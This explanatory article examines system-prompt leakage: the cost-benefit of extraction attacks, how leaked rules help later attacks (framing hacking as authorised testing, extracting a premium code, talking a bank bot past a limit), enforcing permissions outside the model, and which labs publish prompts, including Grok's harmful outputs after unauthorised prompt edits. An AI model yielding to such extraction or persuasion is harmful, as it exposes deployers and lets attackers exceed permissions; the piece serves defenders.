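Delay is also worth more if longer attacks are riskier for the attacker. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* recommends rate limits partly because they give the defender time to notice an attack. Suppose the rival in the example is a business partner who would lose a $1,000 contract if caught. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of exposure, and the attack ends when either happens. The partner then has about a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a 50% chance of gaining at most $580, so the attack isn't worthwhile for them,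 though it might be for an anonymous visitor with no contract to lose.

The rival's gain also differs from the developer's loss. Another hotel might save a few hours by copying the chatbot's prompt but take no guests from the first hotel. If false alarms cost the first hotel $300 in bookings every month, it loses more from the defence than from the theft. Anthropic advises developers to use leak-resistant prompts "only when absolutely necessary". It also recommends leaving out proprietary details that the model doesn't need, since extra content makes the model less likely to obey an instruction not to leak.

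### Does a known prompt make later attacks easier?

A prompt that nobody wants to copy may still help someone attack the application. The instructions that Zheng and colleagues extracted from Claude Code allow help with authorised security testing but forbid destructive techniques. Someone who has read them knows to present a hacking request as an authorised test. SecureFlag adds that descriptions of an application's tools give attackers the names and settings they need to request particular actions. Li and colleagues provide some experimental support for this concern, finding that extracted prompts made later injection attacks more successful.

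The usual answer is to enforce permissions in ordinary software, outside the model. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer who learns about it can try to persuade the model to make an exception. If the bank's payment system rejects every transaction above the limit, persuading the model achieves nothing, so the limit doesn't need to be secret.

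The software also has to get its facts from a reliable source. In one of SecureFlag's examples, the prompt contains a code for premium customers, and an attacker extracts it and uses it to pose as a premium customer. Checking the code in software wouldn't help if the software accepted whatever the user typed. It should look up the customer's status from the account they logged in to. For agents, OWASP recommends dividing tasks that need different levels of access among several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires.

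Permission checks work less well for rules that require judgement. A payment system can compare two numbers, but no simple program can decide whether a question about poisons comes from a worried parent. OWASP recommends using systems outside the model to detect harmful content, but these often rely on language models or other classifiers, which also make mistakes. Knowing the exact wording of a rule that requires judgement may therefore still help an attacker. Code also can't stop someone from using a permission that really exists, so a guest who knows the hotel's discount rule can hold out for the full 15 percent.

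Developers can write even these rules on the assumption that users will read them. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 allows Claude to reproduce songs and poems that first appeared before 1929. A user who reads this could claim that a recent song is older, so the prompt tells Claude to rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's claim. It also tells Claude to keep refusing reworded versions of a request it has already declined. A model may still fail to follow such rules, but they don't depend on secrecy.

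### What the companies publish

Some of the largest AI developers no longer keep all of their prompts secret. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not for their most advanced systems. The EU's code of practice for AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the reports go to regulators, so the prompts can stay private.

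Anthropic has published prompts since August 2024. Its documentation covers the "core" prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, but Willison notes that it leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product. The published app prompts are also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt doesn't mention, the model described detailed rules for using the tool. It said the rules came from one of several separate blocks of instructions that the app adds depending on which features are switched on.

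xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two unauthorised changes, one of which had led Grok to make racially charged statements. In October 2025, xAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub listed a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and its bot on X. But the collection has not always matched the prompts in use. When Grok posted antisemitic material in July 2025, xAI blamed a set of instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published versions. In April 2026, he described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products, which conflicts with xAI's record.

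OpenAI protects some of its prompts more than others. The instructions for its programming tool Codex CLI are in public source code. When the company introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in 2025, Willison got what appeared to be the full prompt by asking for it, and remarked that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to prevent this. OpenAI was less open with GPT-5. Through the API, the model gave the current date even when Willison supplied his own system prompt, so OpenAI was apparently adding hidden text. Another user extracted what seemed to be part of that text, which included the date and a setting for how detailed answers should be, but little that would be valuable to a competitor.

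The companies that publish their prompts make most of their money from models that nobody can rebuild from a page of instructions. Their openness is good evidence that a widely used product can operate with much of its prompt public. It is weaker evidence about a small company whose product is someone else's model plus a carefully written prompt, because publishing that prompt would give away most of what the company sells.
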